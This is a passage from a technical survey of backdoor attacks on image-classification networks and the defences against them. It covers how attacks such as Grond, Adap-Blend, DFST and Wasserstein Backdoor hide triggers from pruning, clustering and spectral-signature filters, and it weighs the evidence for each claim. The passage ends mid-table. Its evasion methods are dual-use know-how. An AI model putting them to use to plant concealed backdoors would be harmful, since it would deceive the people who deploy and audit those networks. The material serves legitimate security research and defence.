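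Tan and Shokri also tested a pruning defence that ranks channels by the absolute difference between their average activations on clean and triggered images. They let the defender use the true trigger, so the ranking closely resembles one by trigger-activated change (TAC). The defence still failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four settings, where the network lost most of its accuracy before the backdoor was gone. These two results are exceptions to what Xu and colleagues later found, that deleting high-TAC channels disables ordinary backdoors.

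For the adversarially embedded VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning removed the backdoor only after clean accuracy had fallen to 20%. Making the backdoor this resistant to pruning took more than thirty times as much training as evading the two data filters. The pruning result suggests that the backdoor came to share channels with the clean task. It doesn't show that the backdoor spread to more channels, because a backdoor can occupy a few channels that the clean task also needs.

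### Shrinking the gap that one defence measures

Tan and Shokri's targeted version is aimed at that pruning defence alone. The attacker first runs the defence on an ordinary backdoored model to find the channels it would delete. They then retrain the model so that each of these channels has $k$ times its former activation on every image, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. If $\bar z_c$ and $\bar z_b$ are a channel's average activations on clean and triggered images, the gap becomes

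$$|k\bar z_c-k\bar z_b|=k\,|\bar z_c-\bar z_b| .$$

With $k=0.01$, averages of 2 and 12 become 0.02 and 0.12, and the gap shrinks from 10 to 0.1. Later layers can amplify the small signal, so the backdoor still works.

On a DenseNet trained on traffic signs, the defence removed the ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about eight points. Against the targeted version, it deleted clean channels first, so accuracy collapsed. The ASR rose because the backdoor's signal grew relative to the other signals that remained.

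This attack doesn't need to spread the backdoor, since the same channels can carry it at a smaller scale. The scaling also applies to clean images, so each channel's normal standard deviation shrinks by the factor $k$. If the retraining meets its goal exactly, a shift of five standard deviations stays at five, and a defender who divides each channel's gap by its normal variation would get the same ranking as before. The success of the targeted version is evidence against scoring channels in raw units, but not against scoring channels in general.

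### Latent alignment

Doan and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a direct measure of distance. Their attack, Wasserstein Backdoor, trains a generator to add faint noise to each picture while penalising any difference between the clean and triggered distributions of latent representations. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In one dimension, it is easy to compute by sorting both sets of points and pairing them in order. For the sets 0, 1, 5 and 1, 3, 6, the paired differences are 1, 2 and 1, so the distance is the square root of their mean square, or 1.41.

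In many dimensions, a common shortcut is to project the points onto random directions and average the results. Doan and colleagues use the final layer's weight vectors instead, rescaled to a standard length. With $C$ classes, the penalty is

$$R=\left(\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}W\big(w_j\cdot h,\;w_j\cdot h'\big)^2\right)^{1/2},$$

where $W$ is the one-dimensional distance between the projected clean representations $h$ and the projected triggered ones $h'$.

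CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the penalty covers at most ten of the 512 latent dimensions. Two distributions that differ only in directions orthogonal to all ten weight vectors have $R=0$, so $R$ is not a valid distance between distributions, although Doan and colleagues state that it is. The penalty therefore doesn't stop the trigger from leaving a trace in those directions, and a joint test could in principle find that trace.

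An attack with one target class has the same conflict as the discriminator, because triggered images must score highly for that class and most clean images must not. The conflict can disappear in an all-to-all attack, where the trigger makes the model classify images from each class as the next class. Each class then receives another class's images in place of its own, so the overall distribution of scores can stay the same.

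The ASR with one target class was about 99% on CIFAR-10. The Rand index of activation clustering was between 0.0002 and 0.10 in the four settings that Tan and Shokri had used, and was lower than theirs in each. The spectral scores of 500 triggered images overlapped with those of 5,000 clean images. These results are good evidence that the shift no longer dominates the variation in the latent space. They don't show how many channels respond, or whether a trace remains in directions that the penalty doesn't cover.

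Zhao and colleagues constrain the features differently in DEFEAT. They attach a small classifier $h_l$ to several layers of a clean network, train these classifiers on clean images, and then freeze them while they implant the backdoor. The added penalty is the average of

$$\sum_l\lambda_l\,\big|h_l(z_l(x))-h_l(z_l(x'))\big| ,$$

where $z_l$ is the output of layer $l$ and $\lambda_l$ is that layer's weight in the sum. It compares each triggered picture $x'$ with its own clean version $x$, so it favours a shorter shift instead of one that lands among the target class's images. The shift can't vanish, because the final layer still has to change its answer. The penalty also leaves the attacker free to use any features that the small classifiers don't read.

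Zhao and colleagues report that DEFEAT resisted fine-pruning. In a VGG16, the ASR was still above 90% after they pruned 95% of the last convolutional layer, although clean accuracy had fallen to about 60%. That layer has 512 channels in the standard architecture, so the backdoor still worked with about 26 of them. This is evidence that the backdoor didn't need many channels, even if the trigger affects many in the intact network. Zhao and colleagues also tested DEFEAT against a fine-tuning method, a trigger-reconstruction method and a method that screens incoming images, but not against any defence that clusters latent representations. The evidence that the trigger is hidden in feature space is therefore indirect.

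### Training away the simple features

Cheng, Liu and colleagues observe in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* that a network often learns a simpler trigger than the attacker intended. Their attack, DFST, uses an image generator to give pictures the look of a sunset. After ordinary poisoning, the network responded just as well to a plain purple tint. ABS, the defence that stimulates one neuron at a time, could reconstruct an equivalent of that tint and detect the backdoor.

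The attackers remove such shortcuts through repeated rounds of what they call detoxification. They look for channels that respond much more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones, and train a second generator to produce pictures that activate those channels. They then retrain the network on these pictures with the correct labels, so that the simple feature stops working as a trigger but the full sunset style still works. Cheng and colleagues report that ABS, Neural Cleanse and a third scanner all failed to detect the resulting models.

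DFST, unlike most of the attacks in this section, has a reported count of affected channels. Cheng and colleagues call a channel compromised if the trigger raises its activation by a large fraction of both its clean value and the highest value in its layer. In a VGG trained on traffic signs, the number of compromised channels fell over successive rounds, especially in the early layers. The number of channels from which they could reconstruct a working trigger fell faster.

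They conclude that more neurons, each behaving less unusually, now represent the trigger. The count is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the count can also fall when the shift shrinks without spreading. Suppose the cut-off is a rise of 1, and 20 channels each rise by 2. The count drops to zero if all 20 rises shrink to 0.9, and also if the same total rise is spread over 80 channels at 0.5 each.

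Later tests gave different results for how well DFST withstands pruning. Xu and colleagues reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 3.5% with Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), whereas earlier tests of CLP by Li, Jiang and Yi left it at 59% or more. DFST's detoxification therefore does not reliably protect the backdoor against channel-wise pruning.

### Hiding with poisoned data alone

A data poisoner can't add a penalty to someone else's training, so Qi and colleagues looked for training images that would have a similar effect. In an ordinary attack, every triggered training image carries the target label, so the network can learn a signal for the trigger that overrides everything else in the picture. Qi and colleagues leave some of the triggered images with their true labels. A network that predicted the target label whenever the trigger was present would get these images wrong. To fit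 all the triggered images, the network has to combine the trigger with other features of each picture, and it learns a weaker signal for the trigger itself.

The correctly labelled images also make the attack less successful. To compensate, Qi and colleagues use weakened triggers in the training set and a stronger one at test time. They also vary the weakened triggers so that the poisoned images do not all move the same way in the latent space. Adap-Blend blends in different parts of a picture, and Adap-Patch varies which faint patch it adds.

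The main tests used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled triggered images, or 0.3% of the training set. The table shows what share of those images each of four latent-space defences found. SCAn and SPECTRE are later and more elaborate than the other two.

| | BadNets | Blend | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR without defence | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Found by spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
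| Found by activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Found by SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Found by SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| ASR after SPECTRE and retraining | 0.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Activation clustering and SCAn already missed plain Blend at this low poisoning rate, so their failure against Adap-Blend shows little about the new method. SPECTRE is the more informative comparison because it found at least 96% of the poisoned images in all six existing attacks. The silhouette scores also fell, to 0.11 for Adap-Blend and 0.09 for Adap-Patch.

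Qi and colleagues then removed parts of Adap-Blend to see which mattered. Without the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE found 67% of the poison. With those images but without the weakened and varied triggers, it found 28%, and the ASR was only 52%. Using less poison was not enough to hide an ordinary Blend attack, since SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images when there were just 50. The adaptive attacks were considerably less well hidden when they used 1,000 mislabelled images. This agrees with the Gaussian model, in which the trigger's direction becomes easier to find as the share of triggered images grows.

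Increasing the number of correctly labelled images made the poison harder to detect but lowered the attack success rate (ASR). With 450 of them, three times the number of mislabelled images, SPECTRE detected nothing and the ASR was 56.5%.

These results are consistent with the trigger shift being shorter and more varied among the training images. If the shift grows in proportion to the trigger's strength, a trigger at half strength produces half the shift and adds only a quarter as much variance along the shift's direction. The defender inspects these weak examples, while the attacker later uses the full trigger. The shorter, more varied shift is an inference, because Qi and colleagues measured the separation between the groups, not the length of the shift or its distribution over channels.

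Pruning gives indirect and ambiguous evidence about the channels. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CLP left Adap-Blend with an ASR of 99.6%. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning cut the ASR to 1.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%. The backdoor's channels evidently did not have extreme weights, and removing them may have damaged the clean task. Either a few channels shared with the clean task or a widely spread shift could produce this pattern.

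When Qi and colleagues trained a linear classifier using the true labels for which images were triggered and which were clean, it still found a direction along which the two groups' distributions differed, though much less than for the ordinary attacks. A real defender has to find that direction without the labels.

Poisoned images that evade latent-space tests can still be caught by other kinds of test. Xu and colleagues tried a defence called CT on Adap-Patch. CT trains a network on the suspect images together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels disrupt what the network learns about ordinary objects but leave the link between trigger and target class intact, so CT flags the suspect images that the network still classifies as labelled. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, CT found 494 and wrongly flagged 570 clean ones. With 150, the number in Qi and colleagues'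 main tests, it found 86 and wrongly flagged 3,825.

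## Attacks that spread the backdoor through the weights

The attacks described so far change the picture, the features or the training data, and any effect on how many channels respond to the trigger is a by-product. Grond, which Xu and colleagues presented in 2025, acts on the channels directly. It is a supply-chain attack, so the attacker has to control training.

### Training against a pruning score

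Grond adapts a defence, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), for use during the attacker's training. CLP scores each channel from its weights and prunes those that score far above their layer's average. After every pass through the training data, the Grond attacker computes the same scores, replaces the weights of any channel that stands out with average ones for that layer, and continues training. If the backdoor relied on a replaced channel, the network has to relearn part of the backdoor in the next pass. Xu and colleagues argue that, over many passes, this spreads the backdoor across many channels, none of which stands out.

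This procedure limits each channel's score but doesn't force the backdoor to spread evenly across channels. Suppose the backdoor needs a total excess of 30 standard deviations in one layer's scores, and the cutoff is three. Training could reach that total with 11 channels just below the cutoff or with 300 channels that each rise by a tenth of a standard deviation. Both arrangements would pass the attacker's check, so finding out which one training produces requires measuring the trained network.

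The other part of the attack is the trigger, a faint pattern that covers the whole image and is the same for every image. To make it, the attacker uses a surrogate, a separate network trained on clean images, and searches for the pattern that most reliably pushes the surrogate's predictions towards the target class. Researchers call this pattern a universal adversarial perturbation. It contains traces of the features networks use to recognise the target class, so the victim network should need to change less to respond to it.

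The attacker adds the pattern only to training images of the target class and leaves all labels correct. On CIFAR-10, where the target class is "bird", a 5% poisoning rate therefore puts the trigger in 2,500 of the 5,000 bird images.

### Survival after pruning and fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues compared Grond with 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 200 classes of ImageNet. They used 17 defences, of which four prune channels, five fine-tune the network, five check a finished model for signs of a backdoor, two screen incoming images and one searches the training set.

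The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest ASR that any of the nine pruning and fine-tuning defences achieved. The poisoning rate is 5% unless stated otherwise.

| Attack | No defence | Mean after four pruning defences | Mean after five fine-tuning defences | Lowest after any of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 33.9 | 34.1 | 1.1 |
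| Blend | 100 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 0.3 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 66.1 | 33.3 | 1.2 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 44.6 | 57.4 | 1.2 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 24.0 |
| Grond | 98.0 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 80.1 |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 76.9 |

The means understate the difference between Grond and the other attacks. Narcissus's mean ASR after pruning is within about seven points of Grond's, but the fine-tuning defence FT-SAM cuts Narcissus's ASR to 24%. Each of the 12 existing attacks fell to 24% ASR or lower under at least one defence. Three of them, the supply-chain attacks DFST, DFBA and SSDT, fell below 10% after either CLP or FT-SAM. At 5% poisoning, Grond's ASR stayed at or above 80% under every defence, and its clean accuracy fell by an average of only 1.0 point after pruning and 1.6 points after fine-tuning.

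Grond's ASR of 87.9% after CLP is the least surprising of these results, because the attacker trained the network to pass CLP's test. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning rank channels differently from CLP, and left ASRs of 94.0% and 85.2%. FT-SAM is a less independent check than these two, because it corrects unusually large weights, which Grond's training has already reduced.

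Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK* and found that developers almost never tested them against an attacker who knew how the defence worked. All four of Grond's developers co-wrote the review.

Xu and colleagues used three of the nine defences on the other two datasets. Grond had the highest mean attack success rate on both. It reached 86.4% on the traffic signs, where Narcissus came second with 77.6%, and 92.2% on the ImageNet classes, where AdvDoor came second with 86.7%.

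### Deleting channels when the trigger is known

Deleting the channels whose trigger-activated change (TAC) exceeded a suitable threshold disabled each of ten ordinary backdoors and left clean accuracy high. When Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to Grond, clean accuracy fell as they removed the high-TAC channels, and they could not separate the backdoor from the ordinary task. This is the strongest test of spreading in their study because it uses the trigger, which no real defender has.

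Alternatively, the channels that respond to Grond's trigger may be the ones that recognise birds, because the trigger imitates features of birds. Deleting even a few of those channels would lower clean accuracy, whether or not the backdoor had spread.

In these experiments, AdvDoor used the same perturbation and target class as Grond but did not repeatedly score channels. If the resemblance to birds were the whole explanation, AdvDoor's high-TAC channels should be just as hard to delete. But AdvDoor was one of the ten attacks for which a suitable threshold existed, so Grond's training procedure evidently changed which channels carry the backdoor, or how many.

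Two other measurements suggest that Grond spreads its backdoor over more channels than other attacks do. Xu and colleagues sorted the trigger-activated change (TAC) values of the 512 channels in the network's last stage, and Grond lacked the few prominent channels visible in the other attacks. The fine-tuning defense FT-SAM changes a few channels far more than the rest in ordinary backdoored models, but in a Grond model its changes were smaller and no few channels stood out. Xu and colleagues show these results as plots, without a participation ratio or a channel count, so it remains unclear whether the backdoor uses 50 channels or 500.

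Xu and colleagues also added random noise to the scales and offsets of the batch normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 84.3% for the network backdoored with Grond and from 94.8% to 82.4% for a clean network. Grond's attack success rate never dropped below 96%.

A spread backdoor should tolerate such noise well. If the noise independently changes each channel's contribution by up to half, a backdoor in one channel could lose half its signal, but the total signal of one spread equally across 500 channels typically changes by about 1.3%, because the gains and losses mostly cancel. A concentrated backdoor with a stronger signal than it needs might also survive the noise, but the experiment did not include one. The experiment does show that a defender could not recognise the Grond model by an unusual loss of accuracy under noise.

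### Separating the spreading from the perturbation

Grond differs from BadNets in both its training procedure and its trigger, so comparing them cannot show which difference makes Grond hard to remove. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained networks with the perturbation alone and with the perturbation plus spreading. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 in percent, including results for InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional architecture.

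| Network | Attack | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Perturbation only | 98.6 | 4.0 | 51.8 |
| ResNet-18 | With spreading | 98.0 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| InceptionNeXt | Perturbation only | 96.8 | 96.6 | 2.4 |
| InceptionNeXt | With spreading | 96.9 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

Spreading made a large difference in three of the four comparisons. It added 84 points against CLP and 28 against FT-SAM on ResNet-18, and 90 against FT-SAM on InceptionNeXt. In the fourth comparison, CLP failed even without spreading, so that result does not show that spreading helps.

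Grond also depends on the choice of perturbation. When the researchers kept its training but replaced the trigger with random noise of the same maximum strength, the attack success rate was 1.3% before any defence. As in other clean-label attacks, the network could recognise the birds without learning the pattern. The test therefore shows that the perturbation affects whether the network learns the backdoor, but it doesn't show how well a random-noise backdoor would resist removal if the network did learn it.

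A trigger that the network does learn, but that is less related to the target class, is a better test of spreading. Xu and colleagues pasted a small picture of a car onto the training images and relabelled them as aeroplanes, again using Grond's training. The ASR was 100% both before and after CLP, but FT-SAM reduced it to 7.4%. Spreading seems to have protected this backdoor against pruning based on the score used in training, but not against fine-tuning.

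Experiments with other networks also suggest that resistance to fine-tuning depends on how well the trigger fits the victim's features, and that spreading cannot always make up for a poor fit. Xu and colleagues attacked a small InceptionNeXt with two perturbations, one computed on a ResNet-18 surrogate and the other on a surrogate of the victim's own architecture. Both attacks included spreading and had an ASR above 90% before any defence. After FT-SAM, the ASR was 2.2% with the ResNet-18 perturbation and 90.1% with the matching one. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM reduced Grond's ASR to 24% or less with either surrogate.

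Xu and colleagues also added spreading to ten existing attacks and then applied the pruning defense ANP. Spreading clearly raised the attack success rate after pruning for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend. BadNets and Blend use triggers unrelated to the target class, so spreading has some effect of its own. Spreading added little to WaNet, IAD and Bpp. The researchers suspect that all such faint triggers rely on a few strong features, and they attribute the small gains to this. But many weak responses could add up to the same score, so the difficulty may lie in the earlier layers, or training may not find the solution that spreads the backdoor.

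### Does the perturbation already fool a clean network?

The attacker designs the perturbation to make a clean surrogate predict "bird". It might have the same effect on other clean networks. If so, part of Grond's ASR would not come from the backdoor, and removing the backdoor would not reduce that part.

Testing the same triggered images on a matching clean network shows how much of the attack success rate (ASR) comes from the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) does this for its own attack and attributes only the difference in ASR between the two networks to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues don't report the clean network's ASR for Grond. Their noise-test table has a column for it, but the column is empty.

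Their other results allow a rough estimate of how often the perturbation would fool an ordinary network. After CLP pruned the ResNet-18 trained with the perturbation alone, the trigger worked on only 4.0% of images, and clean accuracy was still 91.2%. FT-SAM reduced the success rate of AdvDoor, which uses the same trigger, to 1.2%, with accuracy at 92.2%. These repaired networks are close to ordinary ones, but the estimate may be too low, because both defences restrain strong channels or large weights, which could make a network less sensitive to perturbations in general.

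Adversarial training trains a network on deliberately perturbed pictures so that it learns to resist such changes. Xu and colleagues found that, on a ResNet-18 with a Grond backdoor, it raised accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 3.8% to 62.2% but lowered Grond's ASR only from 98.0% to 89.7%. This is further evidence that the trigger does not work mainly through a general weakness to perturbations, because the ASR should then have fallen much further.

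If a perturbation fooled clean networks by itself, it would also work when the attacker poisoned very few images. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues trained Grond at several poisoning rates in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026). On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, the ASR was 60.2% at 5% poisoning and 1.8% at 0.3%, so the perturbation rarely works there without enough poisoned images. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 76.6% with 150 poisoned images. This could be because the backdoor is easy to learn or because the perturbation already works on clean networks.

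These results make it likely that Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from a learned backdoor. This is less certain for the 200 ImageNet classes, where AdvDoor, without any spreading, kept an ASR of 98.9% after FT-SAM and 100% after CLP. Either the backdoor resisted both defences without spreading, or the perturbation also causes clean networks to misclassify these images.

### Measurements on retrained models

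Xu and Picek, who helped develop Grond, also co-wrote *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, which used the original code, so it is a re-run rather than an independent replication. No group without a Grond author appears to have repeated the removal tests.

The attack was somewhat weaker in the re-run. On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 92.9%, compared with 98.0% in the original. The ASR was 58.7% on CIFAR-100 and 76.3% on Tiny ImageNet, where the poisoning rates were lower because each class makes up a smaller share of the dataset. Tajalli and colleagues then retrained the CIFAR-10 attack with different random seeds and two other target classes. The ASR was at least 80% in all 15 models.

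They also measured how much individual channels stand out. The table shows three of their measures for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% poisoning for every attack except DFBA, which edits the weights directly. The highest CLP score is the maximum across all layers, and the highest TAC is the maximum in the last convolutional layer. The combined measure divides each channel's TAC by the TAC of the same channel in a clean network, multiplies the result by the channel's CLP score, and averages these products over the layer.

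| Model | Highest CLP score | Highest TAC | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.1 | – | – |
| BadNets | 6.6 | 3.9 | 16.2 |
| WaNet | 6.3 | 10.7 | 9.3 |
| Narcissus | 7.4 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Grond | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 413 | 10.2 |

DFBA sends its signal through a single channel per layer, and its highest TAC is about 170 times Grond's. The gap between Grond and ordinary attacks is much smaller, and the highest TACs of the 15 Grond models overlapped with those of BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Bpp. A low maximum is also weak evidence of spreading, because it can occur when the whole shift is small.

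The combined measure separates Grond from those four attacks in every run, but Narcissus scores almost as low without any spreading. Both attacks use triggers that imitate the target class. A clean network probably already responds strongly to such triggers, which makes the divisor large and the score small. Most of Grond's low score may therefore come from its trigger rather than from spreading.

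The effect of the training procedure is clearest in the CLP score. Grond's highest score is well below that of every other model in the table, including the clean one. This score ranged from 3.4 to 4.6 over the 15 runs, while the lowest among 28 models with the four ordinary backdoors was 6.0. The clean network also scored higher than Grond on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but not on Tiny ImageNet.

An attacker who removes the outliers may leave a network whose channels are suspiciously uniform. A defender with several clean networks of the same architecture could check for this, but the test would be unreliable. An attacker could let a few harmless channels score highly, and an honest developer might produce uniform channels by limiting large weights.

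Using channels evenly also does not guarantee that triggered images blend in with clean ones. Xu and colleagues regard concealment in feature space as a by-product of Grond's design, and support this with two-dimensional plots at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. At 5%, Tajalli and colleagues measured a silhouette score of 0.44 for Grond on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.51 for BadNets and 0.38 for WaNet. A higher score means that the triggered images form a more distinct group. The score depends on a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances, but it suggests that Grond's triggered images still group together even though no single channel reveals them. The Gaussian model predicts the same, since spreading a shift over more channels does not shorten it. At 0.3% poisoning, a related measure showed far more overlap between triggered images and clean images of the target class.

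### Detection tests

Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond models at each of three poisoning rates and ran five detectors that search a finished model for a trigger. At 5% poisoning, Neural Cleanse and its refinement Tabor each flagged 5 of the 20 models, BTI-DBF flagged 3, and FeatureRE and Unicorn flagged none. At 0.5%, Neural Cleanse flagged only one.

These counts would be easier to interpret alongside results from a matching set of clean models. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of clean networks, it will flag three or more out of 20 clean networks about a third of the time, so BTI-DBF's three detections could be false alarms. It would flag five or more only about 4% of the time.

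IBD-PSC, one of the two methods that screen incoming images, scales up some of the network's parameters and flags images whose predicted class stays unusually stable. It detected almost every BadNets image and not one Grond image. However, Xu and colleagues also report that at a poisoning rate of 1%, the method ranked a random clean image as more suspicious than a random triggered one about 94% of the time. Grond's triggered images were therefore easy to tell apart from clean ones, but their predictions were usually less stable, whereas the method flags the more stable ones. A defender who flagged unusually unstable predictions instead might have caught most of them. At 5% poisoning, the ranking was close to random, so this reversed test would not have worked.

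CT, the defence that searches the training set for poisoned images, gave very different results at different poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 of 47,500 |
| 2.5% | 115 of 1,250 | 7,220 of 48,750 |
| 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 of 49,500 |
| 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 of 49,750 |
| 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 of 49,850 |

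At a poisoning rate of 5%, CT found all but one of the poisoned images. At 2.5%, it found 9% of them and flagged 15% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing at random. The attack success rate was still 95.8% at a poisoning rate of 2.5% and 90.1% at 0.3%, so poisoning fewer images weakens the attack only slightly. CT found every image poisoned by BadNets at all five poisoning rates.

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the trigger being made of bird features. CT's random labels are meant to make the network forget ordinary features, so it forgets the trigger too. This does not explain the success at 5%. Perhaps the network learns the trigger as a separate feature when half of all bird pictures contain it, but the experiments do not test this.

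CT also requires the training images, which a supply-chain attacker need not provide. A defender who had them could train a new network without the attacker's channel scoring, leaving only the perturbation to defend against. On ResNet-18, CLP reduced the ASR of this weaker attack to 4.0%.

Xu and colleagues tried to achieve the effect of spreading with poisoned data alone. Instead of scoring channels, they added the trigger to some correctly labelled images from every class, to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. With many such images, the ASR fell to 1.4% even without a defence. With very few, the ASR was 90.8% before CLP and 5.8% after it. None of the mixtures they tried kept a high ASR after CLP, so Grond's resistance to pruning on this network depended on the attacker's control of training.

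## Finding poisoned training images from all channels together

A data poisoner doesn't control training and also has to leave the altered images in the training set, where the victim can look for them.

For every filter in this section, the defender first trains a network on the untrusted images, records each image's latent representation, and then examines one label at a time. If the target class is "bird", the poisoned images are among those labelled "bird", so that class contains two groups that received the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) gives the intuition that the network classifies a real bird as a bird because of its bird features, but classifies a triggered frog as a bird because of its frog features together with the trigger.

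### Splitting each class in two

Activation clustering tries to separate those two groups. Distances become uninformative in very many dimensions, so the defender first compresses each representation. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduced each image's representation to 10 numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data are far from bell-shaped. The defender then runs k-means with two clusters. The algorithm places two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, and moves each centre to the average of its images. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

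K-means returns two clusters whether or not anyone poisoned the class. The defender therefore computes a silhouette score for each class's split and suspects the classes whose clusters are unusually distinct.

K-means favours the split that leaves the least variance within the clusters. Cutting a bell-shaped class in half removes $2/\pi$, or 0.64, of the variance along the direction of the cut. Separating a poisoned share $\varepsilon$ with trigger shift $\delta$ removes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)|\delta|^2$. If the noise has variance 1 and the shift has length 8, separating the poison removes 3.04 when 5% of the class is poisoned. This is more than the 0.64 removed by halving the class, so k-means finds the poison. At 0.5%, separating the poison removes only 0.32, and k-means cuts the clean images in half instead. If clean bird images have a variance of 10 along some direction, for instance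 because of lighting, halving them removes 6.4, so k-means does that even when 5% of the class is poisoned.

This comparison depends only on the length of $\delta$, so spreading $\delta$ evenly over the channels does not affect it. The compression step can do more harm, because standard software for independent component analysis first keeps only the directions of greatest variance. If a trigger shifts images along a direction with less variance, that shift is lost before the clustering starts.

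Tang and colleagues tested the method on 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks. With a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, the method raised no false alarms against ordinary attacks. They then used an attack whose trigger works only on images from one source class. To teach the network this restriction, they added correctly labeled images from other classes that also contained the trigger, as Adap-Blend does. The false-alarm rate rose to 77.5% on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10.

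Clean classes can also look divided. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for triggers that work on networks nobody had attacked, and compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained triggered ones. The silhouette scores of the two kinds of sets overlapped, and many of the highest scores came from clean sets.

### Scoring images along one direction

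In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) replaced the split with a score for each image. For each label, the defender subtracts the average representation from each image's representation and finds the top singular direction $v$, along which the results vary most. An image's score is the square of its position along $v$. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the defender thinks an attacker could have planted at most, and trains a new network on the rest.

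Tran and colleagues also proved when this works. Let $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ be the average representations of the clean and the poisoned images, and let $\sigma^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The scores separate the groups if

$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

"Separate" here means that there is a cut-off with less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean images above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned images below it.

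The proof starts from the covariance of the mixture. With $\Delta=\mu_D-\mu_W$, it is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D+\varepsilon\Sigma_W+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The variation within the groups contributes at most $\sigma^2$ in any direction. Under the condition, and with less than half of the class poisoned, the last term contributes at least $3\sigma^2$ along $\Delta$. The direction of greatest variance therefore lies within about 35 degrees of $\Delta$, and the two averages are at least $2\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ apart along it. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of either group lies more than $\sigma/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ from its own average, so a cut-off between the two averages separates the groups except for at most that share of each.

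The condition requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the class is poisoned and $35\sigma$ when 0.5% is. This is stricter than necessary for well-behaved data, because Chebyshev's inequality must hold for every distribution with the given variance. In the Gaussian model with 5% poisoned, principal component analysis found the direction of a shift of length 8 almost perfectly.

The condition does not depend on the number of channels. Rotating the coordinates rotates $v$ along with the data and leaves every score the same, so spreading the trigger does not by itself help an attacker. Natural variation does help, because $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance in any direction, including directions unrelated to the trigger. If lighting triples the spread of clean birds along one direction, the guarantee requires a trigger shift three times as long.

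In the original experiments, Tran and colleagues planted 250 or 500 mislabelled images in a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with a coloured pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. They tried 18 backdoors on a ResNet. In the worst case, the filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. With 500 poisoned images, it missed at most seven. The filter still worked after they merged cats and dogs into one class to increase the variation among clean images. It failed when they applied it to the pixels instead of the network's features, which suggests that training amplifies the trigger enough to make it detectable.

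Even when a large share of a class is poisoned, the filter can miss the poisoned images if their features shift too little. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) poisoned 100 of the 800 images in a class but kept their features close to those of clean images. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images per class. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17 poisoned images, but for most pairs of classes the filter caught none. As with Tan and Shokri's attack, the poisoned images must have scored as less unusual than many clean ones.

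### Two channels that look normal on their own

A defender who accounts for how channels vary together can detect triggers that normal variation would hide in each channel alone. In the earlier example, the two channels each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Suppose a trigger raises the first channel by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Neither change is unusual on its own, since about 16% of clean images exceed 1 in the first channel. The combination is unusual because the two channels tend to rise and fall together on clean images. If their values follow a bell curve, 59% of clean images are at least as unusual as one at (1, 1), but only about one in 22,000 is at least as unusual as one at (1, −1).

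Suppose 5% of the images in a class carry this trigger. The table shows the variance along two directions, one in which the channels move together and one in which they move apart.

| | Together | Apart |
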